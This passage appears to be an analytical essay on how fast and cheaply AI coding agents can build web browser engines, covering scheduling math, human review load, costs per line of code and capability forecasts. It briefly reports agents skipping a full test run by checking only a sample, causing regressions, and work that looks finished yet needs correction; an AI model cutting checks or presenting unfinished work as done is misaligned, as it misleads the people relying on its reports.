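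The project takes 25,000 hours of work, or 2.9 years for one agent working without a break. The 2,500 changes that must happen in order take 1,250 of those hours, or 52 days, however many agents there are. A hundred agents sharing the other 23,750 hours finish the project in 62 days, and a thousand finish it in 53.

Programmers call this Amdahl's law. If one agent needs time *T*, a share *s* of the work must happen in order and *N* agents divide the rest evenly, the project takes

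*T* × (*s* + (1 − *s*) / *N*)

The same formula shows which changes to the assumptions would help:

| Case | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 62 days | 53 days |
| Only 1% of the changes in order | 21 days | 11 days |
| 15 minutes for each change | 31 days | 27 days |
| A two-minute full check after every change | 66 days | 57 days |
| A one-hour full check after every change | 186 days | 159 days |

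Reducing the ordered share helps most. A planner can do this by deciding early how the parts of the engine will exchange data. Once the data format for a box is settled, some agents can write the code that creates boxes while others write the code that draws them, testing it on hand-made boxes. Using existing components also removes ordered work, as Cloudflare's engineers did when they built Kitesurf on Blitz and V8. A better model shortens the ordered part too, if it finishes each change sooner or gets more changes right the first time.

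The one-hour check triples the schedule. Agents avoid it by running only a sample of the tests, which led to regressions in five of the eight repair runs in Seconds_0's contest. As a compromise, agents could check several changes together and look for the faulty one only when the group fails.

The example also leaves out collisions between agents. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm tackles one of software's hardest problems* reports that locks slowed twenty agents at Cursor to the pace of two or three. The formula gives that speed for a project in which 30% to 47% of the work has to happen in order. A far smaller share of the work on a browser is sequential, so most of the delay came from the way Cursor had organised the agents.

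Agents have to do some of the work in order, however much money is spent. SWB's seven weeks of work would have cost $7,000 to $10,000 at list prices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers at OpenAI use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. At that rate, SWB's whole budget would last seven to ten hours, but nobody could have built SWB in that time, because Claude had to get simple pages working before it could start on X.

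### The time people need to read

Human review can easily become the slowest part. Reading each of the 50,000 changes for ten minutes would take about 8,300 hours. A team of seven, working eight hours a day, would need about 150 working days, or seven months, while the thousand agents would finish in under two months.

Engineers who want to keep up have to read selectively. The 2,500 changes that must be made in order probably include most of the engine's basic structure, and reading only those would take about 420 hours. The engineers would also need to read all the security code. For the rest, they would rely on tests, comparisons with Chrome and reviews by other agents.

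Experts disagree about how much of a browser's code people need to read. Terzian, the Servo maintainer who criticised FastRender's design, told Buntz that "you need humans in the loop at all levels". Rašić reads none of the code and has had no maintenance problems in seven weeks. His approach is fast, but he uses SWB mainly as a private window. Udinmwen reports that agents' work can look finished and still need substantial correction. In a browser with millions of users, uncorrected faults would affect those users.

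### What it would cost

| Project | Cost at list prices or developer's estimate | Lines of code | Cost per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndexedDB (Lawson) | About $7 | 4,395 | $1.60 |
| URL parser (GPT-5.3-Codex) | $2.88 | 926 | $3.10 |
| JustHTML port to JavaScript (Willison) | $29.41 | 9,000 | $3.30 |
| SWB (Rašić) | $7,000–10,000 | 400,000 | $18–25 |
| C compiler (Carlini) | Just under $20,000 | 100,000 | About $200 |

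Small programs are cheaper per line, probably because an agent can keep most of a small program in its context window. Rašić's spending also covered 500,000 lines of tests, 130,000 lines of tools and 60,000 lines of documentation and specifications. He kept the cost down by giving easy development work to a smaller model, Sonnet, and simple chores such as reading command output to a still smaller one, Haiku. Carlini used Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, for everything. FastRender probably cost more than $100 per thousand lines, even at the low estimate of its token use.

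Software Improvement Group converts 3.16 million lines of code into 110 person-years, which implies about 28,700 lines per engineer per year. If an engineer costs an employer $200,000 a year, including taxes, benefits and equipment, a thousand lines cost about $7,000. At that rate, SWB would have taken engineers 14 person-years and cost $2.8 million, which is 280 to 400 times what the tokens would have cost.

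That ratio overstates the agents' advantage, because they tend to write long programs. FastRender had up to 80 times as much code as the one-agent browser and drew Willison's blog about equally well. If a skilled team could match SWB with a tenth of the code, it would need 1.4 person-years and $280,000, which is still 28 to 40 times what the agents cost.

Ladybird and Servo each have about a million lines of code. At SWB's lowest rate and the C compiler's rate, agents could write an engine of that size for $18,000 to $200,000, compared with $7 million for people. Two engineers directing the agents for six months would add $200,000 in wages, at least half of the total. Wages matter even more for a public browser, which needs seven engineers, at $1.4 million a year, for as long as people use it.

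### How the forecasts fared

In early January 2026, Willison predicted on a podcast that by 2029 somebody would have built a full web browser mostly with AI assistance, and that this wouldn't be surprising. His main reason was the conformance suites, which he called "the cheat code". Within two weeks he had FastRender running and wrote that he might have been off by three years, because its quality was about what he had pictured. He still did not expect such projects to compete with Chrome, Firefox or WebKit soon. On 27 January, after trying the one-agent browser, he raised his forecast, predicting that a small team with AI assistance would build a production-grade browser by 2029.

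Willison's original prediction has come true by his own standard, and SWB now meets it more clearly than FastRender did. A stricter reader could object that a browser isn't "full" if it saves nothing to disk and fails on many complex web applications. The raised forecast looks likely to come true through Ladybird, which has a small team, uses agents and plans a stable version in 2028. Willison did not require the agents to start from nothing. If he had, the 2029 date would be much less certain, because a new engine is estimated to take one and a half to three and a half years, which means finishing between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

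Early in 2026, Greenblatt made a broader forecast about software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. He expected AIs to have a time horizon of years to decades at 50% success on these tasks by the end of the year. He expected the horizon at 90% success to be much shorter, more like hours or days.

The browser and JavaScript projects fit the "years" end of his range. SWB would take people at least a year to build by either of the estimates used for its cost, and Fable 5's JavaScript engine would take them at least months. None of the projects shows a horizon of decades. They also don't provide a success rate, because developers write about the projects that worked and a rate has to include failures. MirrorCode did count failures, and by June no model had fully rebuilt any of its large programs, though failed attempts usually passed at least 90% of the tests. Whether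 an agent can do years of work therefore depends partly on whether passing 90% of the tests counts as finishing it.

Other forecasters were too cautious this year. In January, Cotra forecast that the best model would have a 50% horizon of about 24 hours on METR's software tasks by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, up from about five for Opus 4.5, which was two and a half months older. The estimate was very uncertain (5.3 to 66 hours) because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. The horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, and even at that pace, 12 hours in March would have become about 30 by December.

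### How fast the agents are improving

METR's November measurements suggest that Anthropic's models are improving faster at well-specified tasks, which include implementing web standards. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's main finding, from its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that the models are improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. He adds that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the company made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it.

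Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's time-horizon chart with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving quickly on work a program can check but were weaker on work that needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

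OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures from daily work instead of benchmarks. From March to October, the share of tasks that OpenAI's agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours. The agents succeeded only 25% of the time on the code that runs trained models for users.

An agent with a reliable test can raise its success rate by retrying failed tasks. At October's 46% success rate, five independent attempts would succeed at least once 95% of the time (1 − 0.54⁵), compared with 73% at March's rate. The agent would need about 2.2 attempts for each finished task at October's rate, against 4.3 at March's, so it would get through a list of failing tests nearly twice as fast. Real attempts aren't independent, because some tasks are too hard for a given model, so the actual gain from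 retrying is smaller.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark charts greatly exaggerate what agents can do in practice. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates drawn from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long. He thinks this is partly because benchmarks favour tasks with a clear right answer, while real work is messier.

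Implementing a web standard is one of the few large real-world jobs that resemble a benchmark, because a failing WPT subtest shows what the engine should have done. A researcher's request, by contrast, may be vague or impossible. Naam's figures are therefore a poor guide to how fast agents can raise a WPT score, but a better guide to how fast they can build the parts of a browser that lack such tests, including its basic structure, use of threads and defences against attackers.

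If agents keep improving at well-specified tasks as fast as METR measured at Anthropic, the estimate of two to six months for a new engine to pass 90% of WPT could be too long by the end of 2027. The time needed to make a browser safe for the public will probably shrink more slowly, because much of it depends on judgment, outside attackers and other companies.
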